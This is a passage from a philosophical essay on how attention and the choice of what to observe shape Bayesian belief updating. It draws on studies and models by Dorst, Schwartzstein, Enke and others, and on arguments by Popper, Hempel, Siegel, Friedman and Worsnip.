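Another explanation is that people look longer at a patch because they are already inclined to choose it again. Viewing time would then predict the second choice without influencing it, and would stop predicting it once the experimenters controlled viewing time. Kaanders et al. argue against a version of this idea by saying that biased viewing was related to confidence in the second choice only in the first experiment, but they report a positive relationship in both. They also acknowledge that the display highlighted the chosen patch throughout the trial, which may have drawn people's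 eyes to it.

Biased viewing did not clearly make people's judgements worse. In both experiments, participants were more accurate on the second choice than on the first. In the second experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between free and controlled viewing.

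## Attention and the questions put to what is seen

The participants who compared patches of dots knew what to look for and chose only how long to look. Usually people also have to pick out what matters in what they see, so two people who watch the same scene for the same length of time can get different evidence from it. Dorst illustrates this with a video of a room that changes slowly. Viewers wondering about an exercise ball will see that it disappears. He doubts that they will also notice that a Christmas tree gains lights, a bowl changes color and a blanket turns into a sweatshirt.

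*Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2009) describes an experiment on attention by the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock. Participants briefly saw two crossing lines and judged their relative lengths. In the fourth trial, a small object appeared with the cross, and about a quarter of the participants did not notice it. The experimenters then asked participants whether they had seen anything besides the cross. When another object appeared three trials later, almost everyone noticed it.

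Conditionalization requires a proposition, such as "a small object appeared". Someone must first extract it from the scene, and a scene can supply far more propositions than anyone could record.

### Observing without a question

The philosopher Karl Popper once began a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper (1962), in *Science*, calls the instruction absurd because "Observation is always selective". An observer needs a task or a problem, and she can describe what she sees only in words that already class some things as similar. Popper also tells of a man who wrote down everything he could observe throughout his life and left his notes to the Royal Society as evidence. He remarks that observations, unlike beetles, are not worth collecting.

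The students could see the lecture room but had no evidence partition. One could have counted the windows and another could have timed Popper's pauses, and both would have written down truths. Popper took such cases to support his view that scientists invent theories and then try to refute them, instead of deriving them from observations. The classroom example supports a weaker conclusion, which a Bayesian can accept. Observers need a question before they can record anything, but their choice of question doesn't determine the answer, just as deciding to count the windows doesn't determine how many there are.

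Popper argues that no two events are exactly alike, so one event repeats another only from some point of view. He is replying to Hume, who thought that we come to expect regularities because we have seen them repeated. Popper cites a report of puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette once and, days later, ran from a rolled piece of white paper. For the puppies, the paper was a repetition of the cigarette. Goodman's green and grue emeralds raise the same difficulty.

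The philosopher Carl Hempel rejected a more ambitious version of the idea that facts come first. *Recent Problems of Induction* quotes an account of science in which a mind of superhuman power starts by recording all facts "without selection or a priori guess as to their relative importance". Hempel objected that even this first step would never end, because there is no limit to the facts one could record about the grains of sand on a single beach. The mind could not record only the relevant facts either, because relevance depends on a hypothesis, and the mind is not supposed to have one at this stage.

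Hempel's main example in *Scientific Inquiry* is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital. In 1844, 260 of the 3,157 mothers in his maternity division died of childbed fever, a much higher rate than in the division next door. One conjecture was that the priest terrified the women when he walked through the ward to reach the dying, behind an attendant ringing a bell. To test it, Semmelweis persuaded the priest to take another route without the bell. Nobody testing that conjecture had a reason to ask whether the doctors washed their hands. Semmelweis had a reason once he suspected that doctors and students were carrying infectious matter from the bodies they dissected.

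For a Bayesian, a fact is relevant if at least two of the hypotheses an agent is considering give it different probabilities. Those hypotheses therefore affect which facts seem worth recording, as well as what the agent concludes from them. Still, Semmelweis's interest in hands did not cause deaths to fall when the doctors washed theirs. The choice of a question can bias the result if the choice depends on the answer, as it does in a model Dorst built.

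### The fans and critics of Professor Polder

Dorst's 2024 model concerns a fictional Professor Polder, whose comments in discussions are aggressive half the time and insightful half the time. The two traits are independent, so a quarter of his comments are both and a quarter are neither. His fans and critics know these proportions, but they can ask only one question about each comment they hear, either "Is it aggressive?" or "Is it insightful?" They then conditionalize on the true answer.

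If a comment is aggressive, critics notice that and nothing else. If it isn't, they ask only whether it is insightful. If a comment is insightful, fans notice only that, and otherwise they ask only whether it is aggressive.

| The comment is | A critic notices that it is | Critic's probability that it is aggressive | A fan notices that it is | Fan's probability that it is insightful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
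| aggressive only | aggressive | 1 | aggressive | 1/2 |
| both | aggressive | 1 | insightful | 1 |
| insightful only | insightful | 1/2 | insightful | 1 |
| neither | not insightful | 1/2 | not aggressive | 1/2 |

Half the comments are aggressive, and the critic becomes certain that these are. For the other half, her probability of aggression stays at 1/2, because being insightful is independent of being aggressive. Her average posterior for aggression is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although her prior was 0.5. The fan's average posterior for insight is likewise 0.75. Each is right on average about the other trait, since the critic's posterior for insight and the fan's for aggression both average 0.5.

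After 100 comments, the average critic thinks about 75 were aggressive, and the average fan thinks about 50 were. Dorst calls Polder "rather aggressive" if more than 55 of the comments were aggressive. A typical critic is over 99% confident of this, and a typical fan is about 10% confident. Both heard the same comments, and neither believed anything false about any comment they noticed. Anyone who knew the critic's habits could have predicted her change of mind, which violates the equality between prior and expected posterior that Dorst calls the martingale property.

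The critic does even worse if she has to learn how often Polder is aggressive. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior over that rate. After 100 comments, she has noticed about 50 that were aggressive and has never noticed when one was not. If she treats those 50 as a fair sample, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 51/52, or about 98%, that the next comment will be aggressive.

### What the critic leaves out

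The critic updates correctly when she notices aggression but incorrectly when she notices something else. "Insightful" is true both of comments that are only insightful and of comments that are also aggressive. But she never notices the insight in an aggressive comment, so she gets the report "insightful" with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Coarsening at random therefore fails, as it did when the woman looked at a die and chose what to say about it, except that here the critic is both speaker and listener.

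She can correct the calculation by also conditioning on which question she asked. If she asked about insight, the comment was not aggressive, and her probability for aggression should fall to 0. Her average posterior is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as her prior.

Real habits are less rigid. Let p be the probability that she asks about aggression when a comment is aggressive, and q the probability that she asks about it when the comment is not. If she ignores her choice of question, an aggressive comment takes her to 1 with probability p and otherwise leaves her at 1/2, for an average of (1 + p)/2. A comment that is not aggressive takes her to 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves her at 1/2, for an average of (1 − q)/2. Overall,

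average posterior = 1/2 + (p − q)/4

In Dorst's milder version of the model, p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, so the average is 60%. The bias disappears only when p equals q, for example when she tosses a coin to choose her question. She can ignore half of what Polder does without being misled, as long as what she ignores does not depend on whether he is being aggressive.

### Can she allow for her own habits?

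Dorst grants that people who knew their own biases perfectly could in principle correct for them. But he replies that real people lack this knowledge, because their habits of attention mostly operate below awareness. To notice a pattern in their own reactions, they would also have to ask a further question, and they are already short of attention.

The milder critic's notes show how hard the correction would be. Of 100 comments, she will typically record 45 as aggressive and 25 as not aggressive, and ask about insight for the other 30. If she knew p and q, she would give each of those 30 a 1/6 probability of being aggressive, bringing her total to 50. But if she knows neither p and q nor how often Polder is aggressive, the notes fit two explanations equally well. Polder may be aggressive half the time, and she may be 1.8 times as likely to ask about aggression when a comment is aggressive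 as when it isn't. Or he may be aggressive 64% of the time, and she may be equally likely to ask in both cases. The shopper who read online reviews without knowing who writes them had the same problem.

Sharing observations is not enough either. If a strict critic and a strict fan tell each other everything they noticed but continue to ignore why they noticed it, they will know whether each comment was aggressive, except for those that were only insightful. They give those comments a 1/2 probability of being aggressive, and so estimate that 62.5% of all comments were aggressive. By the same reasoning, they estimate that 62.5% were insightful. They now agree, but both estimates are wrong, even though the fan's estimate for aggression was correct before the conversation.

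All this supports Dorst's reply as an explanation of why such disagreements last. The reply is weaker as an argument that they must last, because the critic does not need to inspect her own mind to find the slant in her impressions. She could pick twenty comments at random from a transcript and judge whether each was aggressive. This would make p and q both equal to 1, and the result would reveal the slant.

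The published model establishes the figures for the habits it specifies, but Dorst presents two further claims as conjectures. The first is that almost any correlation between the truth and the question asked will produce similar results. The formula above confirms this for his own example, where any difference between p and q biases the average, but it doesn't cover other priors or longer lists of questions. The second is that polarization will usually persist after people discover that they disagree, which he says he hasn't yet proved.

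### A factor that nobody writes down

In Dorst's model, the critic's habits are fixed. In the economist Joshua Schwartzstein's model, what an agent notices depends on what he already believes to be important. His example is a student who wants to predict whether people will be friendly in conversation. In this example, everyone is friendly during recreation and nobody is friendly at work, whatever their occupation. The student meets people in the following proportions:

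| | Not a professor | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| At work | 25% | 25% |
| During recreation | 40% | 10% |

If he always remembers a person's occupation but never the situation, he will find that 62% of non-professors (40 of every 65) and 29% of professors (10 of every 35) are friendly. He will conclude that professors are less friendly, and will give a professor at a party a 29% chance of being friendly when the true figure is 100%.

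The student starts with some probability that the situation matters, and he records it only while that probability is above a threshold, which is higher the busier he is. If he starts below the threshold, he records nothing about situations and gets no evidence that they matter, so his probability doesn't change. Schwartzstein proves that, with a constant threshold, an agent is certain to end up either always recording the factor or never recording it. The agent who gave up on the better option after one failure was stuck in a similar way, but she would have had to give something up to get more evidence, whereas the student could have recorded the situation at every meeting.

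The theory limits which errors can last. The student's forecasts have to match the frequencies of what he does record, so he can't go on believing that professors are almost never friendly. Schwartzstein contrasts this with confirmation bias, in which people misread new evidence as support for what they already think, and which could preserve almost any first impression.

The gaps in the student's records are less damaging than the gaps in the critic's. Whether he records the situation depends on his earlier beliefs, not on what the situation is. His data are therefore missing at random, and by Rubin's theorem he can ignore how the gaps arose, provided he averages over the values the missing data could have had. Schwartzstein's student instead treats "not recorded" as if it were a situation of its own, in which occupation evidently makes a difference, and becomes certain that occupation matters.

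A more careful student would see that his records fit another explanation equally well, in which only the situation matters and he tends to meet professors at work. (Schwartzstein assumes that the student knows the proportions in the table.) The careful student would stay unsure which explanation is right and might start taking notes. He could get this far just by admitting that he does not know where the conversations took place, without knowing anything about his habits of attention.

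An agent whose busyness varies will sometimes record the situation even though he thinks it unimportant, and Schwartzstein shows that he eventually learns the truth. How quickly he learns depends on how hard it is to explain what he has seen without the missing factor, not on the size of his error, so a large error can be slow to correct.

### Seaweed

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested a version of this theory with Indonesian farmers who grow seaweed by tying pieces of it, called pods, to lines in the sea. Almost all the farmers had an opinion about the best distance between pods, but about 85% did not know how large their own pods were and would not guess what size would be best.

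The researchers then varied both spacing and pod size on the farmers' own plots. The farmers were close to the best spacing but far from the best pod size. They had been cutting pods of many sizes for years, so their harvests already contained the relevant evidence. Taking part in the trial produced more data of the same kind but changed their methods very little. They changed their pod sizes after the researchers showed them a summary of their own yields broken down by pod size.

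In the model behind the study, the farmer is a Bayesian who decides what to attend to by weighing the effort against the expected gain. If his prior probability that pod size matters is low enough, he won't look at it, and Hanna and colleagues show that his losses can be far greater than the small effort he saves. The experiment fits this account well, but it does not completely isolate the effect of attention. The summary directed farmers to pod size and also saved them the work of comparing yields, and either could explain the result.

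### Told the rule and ignoring it

Neither the critic nor the student has a description of the process that filters the evidence. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, gave people such a description and tested whether they used it. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Participants first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Before starting, participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly.

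In one round, the first number was 150, so most participants guessed "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100 under the rule, so each had an expected value of 70, and the Bayesian estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The mean answer of the 74 participants in this condition was 119. A control group of 40 saw the same four numbers, with a 70 in place of each hidden one, and its mean answer was 110.

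Enke scored each answer from 0 for the Bayesian estimate to 1 for the average of the visible numbers. Over eight rounds, the group with hidden numbers scored about half a point higher than the control group. Only about half of the participants followed a consistent rule, and 87% of those were either almost exactly Bayesian or ignored the hidden numbers altogether. The others made scattered errors that leaned toward ignoring the hidden numbers. Another group got feedback on six earlier rounds and did no better.

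Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers did not come to mind. Several further conditions count against the idea that these participants mainly thought of the hidden numbers but could not work out what to do about them. In one, the computer hid numbers at random, so participants only had to give each hidden number its ordinary expected value of 100. Many of them still averaged only what they saw. In another, Enke made the visible numbers harder to add up without making the hidden ones harder to infer, and neglect increased. Adding a line of advice to also pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the mean score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

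A person therefore has to know the protocol and also think of it when she updates. This strengthens Dorst's practical point. A critic who had read a full report on her own habits of attention might still forget it while listening to Polder. But the effect of the hint suggests that a reminder at the right moment could correct much of the error.

### Features and hypotheses that get too little attention

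People can also neglect information that is on the page in front of them. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, ask why people sometimes react too strongly to news and sometimes too weakly. How far someone should revise her beliefs depends on several features of a problem. In their model, a person with limited attention starts from an expectation about each feature, based on experience with similar problems, and adjusts it only partway toward the actual value:

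perceived value = α × actual value + (1 − α) × expected value

Here α is the attention she pays to that feature, from 0 to 1.

An earlier version, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025), describes an experiment with the monthly profits of imaginary firms. Some participants forecast later profits, and others judged whether a firm was good or bad. The experimenters varied the size of a surprise in one month's profits and its persistence, which is the share of the surprise that carries over to the next month. They estimated that forecasters expected a persistence of 0.9 and gave the actual persistence an attention weight of 0.4. If the actual persistence is 0.1, the formula gives a perceived persistence of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.58. A forecaster who sees the surprise correctly would then revise next month's forecast almost six times as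 much as she should. Participants who judged firms had an estimated attention weight of zero for persistence, which means they ignored it.

When the experimenters used extra questions to draw attention to persistence, participants responded more to persistence and less to the size of the surprise. This suggests that reminders meant to cure neglect of one feature may reduce attention to another. The wording of a question also mattered. People behaved as if they expected a persistence of 0.9 when asked about long-run profits in a forecasting survey, but 0.1 when asked about average profits in a survey on judging firms, although the two questions had the same correct answer.

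Attention to hypotheses can be uneven too. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) describes an investor who sees an asset's price rise. The asset may be one of five equally probable types, with chances of a price rise of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the best type from 20% to 28%. But a price rise brings the best type to mind most readily, so the investor may concentrate on it and raise its probability further. In experiments with colored balls drawn from bags of known composition, participants reacted too weakly when there were two possible bags. With three bags, the majority reacted too strongly, and overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to eleven. As with Polder's critics, what people saw influenced what they attended to next, but these participants had recorded the evidence correctly and misjudged only what it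 implied.

### Bayesians with a wrong model, or not Bayesians?

Dorst calls the fans and critics he describes Bayesians because each update conditions on the true answer to a question. But conditionalization requires agents to update on everything they learned. If the critic knew she was asking about insight and didn't condition on that fact, she broke the rule. If she was unaware of the choice of question, she followed the rule, but the propositions she might learn overlap, so they don't form a partition. She is then like the agent who reads an unmarked clock and can't tell exactly what her evidence is.

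Economists often take an outside observer's view and ask whether some model of the evidence would make an agent's beliefs Bayesian. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) quotes a remark by Bohren and Daniel Hauser that the line between non-Bayesian updating and having a wrong model is "fuzzy". The paper's own example is a text message asking for money. Suppose a family member would send one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, and an acquaintance with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 if not. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so someone who starts at 50% should end up 67% confident that the sender is in need, whichever of the two sent it.

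Now suppose she gives a 1% probability to the message being a scam, and scammers always ask for money. She should be 66% confident that the family member is in need but only 50.2% confident about the acquaintance, because a message that would be so rare without scammers is probably a scam. An observer who knew only the stated probabilities might call her irrational. Noor and Yang prove that, under their other assumptions, an agent who responds to a message's rarity in this way can always be described as a Bayesian who does not fully trust the source.

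They also report a test by Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv. A set of beliefs passes if the prior lies strictly inside the range spanned by the possible posteriors. The strict critic's posteriors for aggression are 1/2 and 1. Her prior of 1/2 is at the edge of that range, so no average that gives weight to both posteriors can equal it, and she fails. The milder critic sometimes notices that a comment is not aggressive, which adds a posterior of 0, and she passes. Her beliefs are those of a Bayesian who thinks she chooses her questions by tossing a coin. The strict critic would also pass if we counted the posterior she would have after noticing that a comment was not aggressive, although she never notices this.

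Passing such a test shows little, since the model that lets an agent pass may be one that nobody would believe. Noor and Yang therefore ask for a plausible explanation of why the agent holds it. The milder critic's model has such an explanation, because most people assume that they pay attention evenly. The model for Schwartzstein's student is less natural, because it treats forgetting where a conversation took place like having the conversation in a third kind of place. Enke's participants are the hardest to defend in this way. Those who averaged the visible numbers acted as if there were no others, although their answers to questions minutes earlier showed they knew there were.

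The label matters because the two problems need different remedies. More comments from Polder will not help a critic with a wrong model of her own attention, because her estimate will settle on the wrong figure, as it can whenever the truth is missing from the hypothesis space. She needs evidence about what she overlooks, such as the random sample from the transcript. A person who has the right model but doesn't think of it needs a reminder while she is updating. The farmers had the data but had never considered pod size, and they changed their methods only after someone else had analyzed its effect in those data for them.

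## Whether posterior beliefs rest on prior decisions about what to observe

The seaweed farmers could have conditionalized perfectly on everything they noticed and still not have known how large to cut their pods. Cases like theirs suggest a general argument against the idea that a Bayesian lets the data decide:

1. An agent's posterior depends on her prior and on the evidence she received.
2. The evidence she received depends on what she attended to and chose to observe.
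3. She made those choices before the evidence arrived, on grounds that it could not supply.
4. Therefore, her posterior rests on prior decisions about what to observe.

Under the rule of conditionalization, an agent's posterior depends on her evidence, but which evidence she seeks can matter very little. If she wants to know whether it is raining, she can look out of any window or ask anyone who has just come in, and her posterior will be almost the same. The choice matters when the available observations would lead to different posteriors.

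Suppose two mechanics, Ruth and Sam, separately examine the same broken machine. Each gives a probability of 40% to a faulty pump, 40% to a faulty valve and 20% to faulty wiring, and each has time to check only one part. Checking the pump has the same expected information gain as checking the valve, so they choose arbitrarily, Ruth the pump and Sam the valve. The fault is in the wiring, so each finds that the part they checked works. Ruth is now 67% confident that the valve is faulty, and Sam is certain that it isn't. They started with the same prior and the same aim, and neither made a mistake. If they share their results, both will know that the fault is in the wiring, but until then their posteriors differ only because they chose to check different parts.

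### Evidence that nobody chose

Ruth decided what to look at, but much evidence arrives without any decision. Saint-Croix (2024), in *The Epistemology of Attention*, separates voluntary attention, which an agent's desires and intentions control, from involuntary attention, which they don't. A person who finds herself brushing an ant off her leg never decided to look for ants. If she then tries to find out what is attracting them, she is choosing what to observe. Involuntary attention doesn't always respond to the surroundings, since a mind can wander from topic to topic by itself. Past choices can also shape it. Birdwatchers who train themselves to pick out a rare call in a noisy forest may later notice one without trying.

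People can also encounter evidence through choices they made for other purposes. Reason (2017) reports a study by the media researchers Fletcher and Nielsen of people who use social media for reasons other than news but come across news there. In the United States, these people had used an average of 3.29 news sources in the previous week, compared with 1.8 for people who did not use social media. Those who used social media for news averaged 5.16. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and attitudes to news. This doesn't prove that social media caused them, and several sources may carry the same story. But when someone logs in to see a friend's photographs and reads about an election, other people have selected that evidence for her.

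The claim that evidence depends on attention and choice is therefore true only if it also covers other people's choices and selection that nobody decided on. Eddington's net would have biased the catch just as much if it had drifted into the sea by accident. This qualification weakens the conclusion that posterior beliefs rest on prior decisions about what to observe, but it doesn't mean that the data alone determine those beliefs.

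### Where the choices start

A doctor can't use a test's result to decide whether to order that test, but she can use earlier results, as when she orders an accurate test because a cheap one came back positive. So it is misleading to say that she makes her choices before seeing the evidence, since she makes most of them after seeing a good deal of it.

This reply raises the same question about the earlier evidence. If an earlier choice produced that evidence, one can ask what guided that choice. Either the series of choices goes back forever, or it starts with a choice that no evidence guided.

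An ideal Bayesian could settle the whole series at once by making a plan. Ruth's plan might be to check the pump and then, if the pump works and she has time, the valve. The later steps depend on what she finds, but she has to choose the plan before she finds anything. She can still have reasons for her choice, because she can compare plans by their value of information, calculated from her prior and aims. For an agent who plans this way, choosing what to observe first adds no assumption about the world beyond those already in her prior.

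An agent's prior and aims don't always determine what she chooses to observe. When two plans tie, something else has to break the tie, as it did for Ruth and Sam. She also can't calculate the value of an observation that hasn't occurred to her. And because aims affect which observations people choose, two people with the same prior can reach different posteriors if they care about different things. This difference need not come from wishful thinking. Clara had a good reason to check the valve when only the valve was under guarantee.

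Earlier evidence can guide later choices about what to observe only through a prior, and the prior can have a large effect. Suppose a newspaper is either well informed, and right about 90% of policies, or no better than a coin toss, and Vera doesn't know which. It publishes verdicts on ten unrelated policies, and each time Vera was already 70% confident of the answer it gives. The probability that a well-informed paper would agree with her on a policy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Each agreement therefore multiplies her odds that the paper is well informed by 1.32, and ten agreements multiply them by 16. Walter was 70% confident of the opposite answer each time, so for him the probability that a well-informed paper would give each verdict is only 34%, and the ten verdicts divide his odds by 47. After seeing the same evidence, Vera subscribes and Walter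 looks for another paper.

For human beings, the series of choices probably doesn't start with a decision. A newborn sees whatever is in front of it, and its first habits of attention are inborn. In *Can Selection Effects on Experience Influence its Rational Role?*, the philosopher Susanna Siegel mentions that some psychologists are naturally read as crediting infants with built-in beliefs about causes, agents and numbers. She observes that these beliefs didn't come from reasoning but may still be rational and may support other beliefs. If so, inquiry can also start from a point that wasn't chosen on evidence without making everything that follows irrational. The regress is a threat only if a justified belief requires that the search behind it was justified too.

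### Causes and reasons

A woman opens her curtains to check the weather and sees that her neighbor's house is on fire. If she had stayed in bed, she would not believe this, so her belief depends causally on her decision to open the curtains. But her reason for believing it is that she can see flames, not that she decided to open the curtains.

The conclusion that posteriors "rest on" decisions is ambiguous in the same way. Ruth's decision to check the pump explains why she suspects the valve and Sam doesn't. But she would justify her suspicion by saying that the pump works and that valves fail more often than wiring. Sam can give an equally good justification for his certainty that the valve is fine. Two people with different evidence can both be justified in holding conflicting opinions.

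A choice about which data are observed becomes relevant to justification when selection is not ignorable, as in the Monty Hall problem, and an agent who knows about the selection must account for it. It is harder to say whether a careless search can make a belief irrational even if the agent has accounted for everything she knows.

Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, defend the view that a person is justified in having whichever attitude to a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) fits the evidence she has at the time, however she came to have it. They discuss the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's case of a conceited young physicist who presents a paper and pays no attention when a senior colleague makes a devastating objection. Kornblith considers the physicist's continued belief in his theory unjustified, because it results from irresponsible behavior. Feldman and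 Conee reply that if the physicist notices that his colleague is objecting, he has evidence against his theory and may no longer be justified in believing it. But if he is too absorbed in admiring his own paper to notice anything, they argue, his evidence hasn't changed, so he is as justified as before. They accept that the episode reflects badly on his character, but hold that "Justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions."

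Conversely, they hold that a person can be blameless for having an unjustified belief. A paranoid man who can't help believing that someone is spying on him doesn't deserve blame for it, but the belief is unjustified because he has no evidence.

The physicist can keep his justified confidence by not listening to criticism, which is uncomfortable. A Bayesian can remove some of the discomfort. If the physicist knows that he seldom hears criticism, then remembering none is only weak evidence that there was none, and he should be less confident than a colleague who listens. This doesn't help if he has no idea how seldom he hears it.

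### Searching for red things

Siegel argues that the way a person searches can weaken the justification for her belief, even when she is unaware of the problem. In Siegel's example, an experimenter shows a participant a crowded picture and asks her to find all the sad faces, then all the happy ones. The experimenter confirms that she succeeded both times, then asks her to find all the red things. She secretly hopes that red things are generally square, and this hope directs her attention without her knowledge, so she sees only the red squares and misses the other red shapes. She concludes that all the red things in the picture are square. Siegel compares her with someone who has no such hope and misses the other shapes by bad luck. Do their experiences support the conclusion equally well?

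Suppose the red things in the picture are either all square or include three that are not, and that an ordinary search misses each of those three independently with a probability of 10%. An ordinary searcher will certainly find only squares if there is nothing else to find, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so if there is, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. But a person whose hope keeps her from noticing the other shapes will find only squares in either case, so the true ratio for her search is 1. The experimenter has just praised both people twice, which gives them good reason to think that they search normally, so both will multiply their odds by 1,000. If rationality requires only that they conditionalize on what they know, they are equally rational, though the hopeful one has the wrong likelihoods.

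Siegel thinks the hopeful searcher's experience gives less support to the searcher's conclusion. She grants that each sighting of a red square is good evidence that that thing is red and square. But the conclusion that all the red things are square also requires what she calls a compound experience. This consists of seeing the red squares, continuing to look and finding nothing else, and it presents those squares as all the red things there are. Similarly, a glance at an egg carton can present three eggs as all the eggs in it, whereas a glance at three pens on a cluttered desk leaves open whether there are others.

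Siegel then compares this experience with a belief formed by wishful thinking. If someone sees a few red squares and concludes that all of them are square because they hope so, their belief is irrational, and anything they infer from it inherits the defect. In the picture search, hope also moves the person from an open question to a settled answer. Siegel argues that experiences, like beliefs, endorse a view of how things are, so an experience that depends on hope in this way should pass on the defect too. To the objection that we don't call experiences irrational, she answers that a wishful belief is bad because of how it depends on the wish, and that an experience can depend on a wish in the same way.

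The comparison is imperfect. The wishful thinker goes beyond evidence she could see was incomplete, while the hopeful searcher completes a search she has good reason to trust. Nobody would call the searcher's conclusion irrational if an experimenter had hidden the other red shapes, so Siegel's argument works only if it matters that the filter was in the searcher's own mind. It seems to matter in Siegel's more realistic case, where a hiring committee biased against some group notices real weaknesses in candidates from that group but never attends to their strengths. Many people would hesitate to call the committee's low opinion of these candidates reasonable, even though the weaknesses are real.

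### Whether gathering evidence falls under epistemic norms

Everyone in this debate can agree that the committee should have looked harder, but they disagree about whether "should" expresses an epistemic norm, the kind that applies to belief, or a practical or moral one.

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that epistemic norms and norms of inquiry form a single set. She imagines that she needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, so she stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour and counts. In that hour she could learn many facts about the people around her, or draw conclusions from things she already knows, but she would lose count. Under a norm of inquiry, anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means, so she ought not to form these other beliefs. A familiar epistemic norm nevertheless permits them, because it permits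 her to believe anything for which she has excellent evidence.

Friedman prefers to resolve the conflict by giving up the general permission to believe what the evidence supports. Suppose a diner who should be working out her share of the bill instead listens to the next table and learns that a stranger had 28 guests for Thanksgiving. She now knows this, but on Friedman's view she may not have been permitted to form the belief. Philosophers usually assume that knowledge is justified and that forming a justified belief is permissible, and they would have to give up one of those assumptions. Friedman acknowledges this consequence and accepts it because she thinks the alternative is arbitrary. She charges epistemology with "temporal parochialism" for examining the moment someone forms a belief and neglecting the search that came before it.

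The conflict is milder for a Bayesian. Conditionalization requires an agent to respond to what she has learned, but it doesn't require her to learn anything in particular. If Friedman doesn't notice a passer-by's hat, she has nothing to conditionalize on. A difficulty remains because an ideal Bayesian instantly draws the conclusions that follow from what she already knows, and people don't. Saint-Croix illustrates this with the film *12 Angry Men*. One witness testified that he heard the killer shout just before the body fell, and another testified that she saw the stabbing through the last two cars of a passing train. All the jurors have heard both, but only one realizes that the train would have been roaring past the first witness's window, so he couldn't have heard the shout. The other jurors had the evidence but needed someone to direct their attention to the connection. In cases like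 this, it is hard to separate gathering evidence from responding to it.

Several philosophers have resisted Friedman's proposal. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* argues that norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical. *Inquiry and the epistemic* holds that they answer a different type of question from the traditional norms of belief. According to a symposium in Syndicate, David Thorstad points out that we usually criticize inquiries on practical grounds, for example by telling someone that looking into a conspiracy theory is a waste of time. He adds that we can explain how inquiry works without assuming that it has its own epistemic norms.

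Those who believe in epistemic norms on gathering evidence can reply that we sometimes criticize how people gather it without thinking that they have wronged anyone or acted against their own interests. If a friend recommends a medicine and we discover that she has read only the manufacturer's leaflet, we trust her less about medicines, even if the leaflet supports everything she said. We do lose trust in such cases, but lower trust need not be a criticism. We also stop relying on a thermometer that hangs in the sun, because its readings are probably wrong, even though a thermometer can't violate norms.

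Saint-Croix has a better argument. Evidentialists say we should believe what our evidence supports, generally because doing so gives us the best chance of accurate beliefs. But if someone attends only to sources she expects to support what she would like to believe, following her evidence no longer serves that purpose. Saint-Croix concludes that evidentialists need norms for attention, although she does not want epistemology to become entirely a theory of inquiry.

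The argument shows that anyone who values evidence for the sake of accuracy has the same reason to care about how she gathers it. It doesn't show that a belief formed after a poor search fails to fit the evidence. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* accepts both points. It keeps the evidentialist account of justification and adds a separate epistemic duty to acquire evidence. On this view, Kornblith's physicist can have a justified belief and still have failed in a duty by not listening. That seems to describe him more accurately than either claim alone.

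### The reader of agreeable newspapers

Suppose Vera now reads only newspapers that share her politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* quotes the mathematician William Clifford, who wrote in 1877 that the life of a man who purposely avoids books and company that question his beliefs is "one long sin against mankind". But Vera updates perfectly on what she reads, so it is not obvious what she is doing wrong.

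She is 70% confident that a new policy works, and she knows how the papers behave:

| Newspaper | Praises the policy if it works | Praises it if it fails | Vera's probability after praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Opposing | 40% | 5% | 95% | 60% |

Praise from the agreeable paper moves her only a little, because she expected it. Before she reads the paper, her expected posterior is 70%, as it would be for any paper. The agreeable paper may be the better choice if she has time for only one. Suppose she will vote for the policy if she thinks it will probably work. Criticism from the agreeable paper would change her vote, but nothing in the opposing paper could, because even its criticism leaves her at 60%. By her calculation, she has a 78.5% chance of voting correctly if she reads only the agreeable paper and a 70% chance if she reads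 only the opposing one. If she reads both and their errors are independent, the chance is 79.3%.

All this depends on her knowing that the agreeable paper praises 60% of failures. If she thought it praised only 5% of them, the same praise would make her 98% confident, without any error in her arithmetic.

In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, Worsnip considers whether a reader's choice of newspapers is open to epistemic criticism, or only her beliefs. He calls the view that only her beliefs are the austere view. Its defenders can say that a reader with biased sources must discount them, and that if she doesn't, the fault lies in her beliefs. Worsnip adapts an example from Roger White, in which every economist at a party expects interest rates to rise. Their agreement is impressive until a guest learns that someone at the door asked each economist for a forecast and shot those who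 didn't predict a rise. The guest should then discount what the surviving economists tell her.

Worsnip replies that a guest who can't know about the shootings needn't discount anything. By the same reasoning, a reader who doesn't realize how selective she is can respond correctly to her evidence without discounting it. Yet she still seems open to criticism, because she created the filter herself. On the austere view, only beliefs can be at fault, which rules out this criticism.

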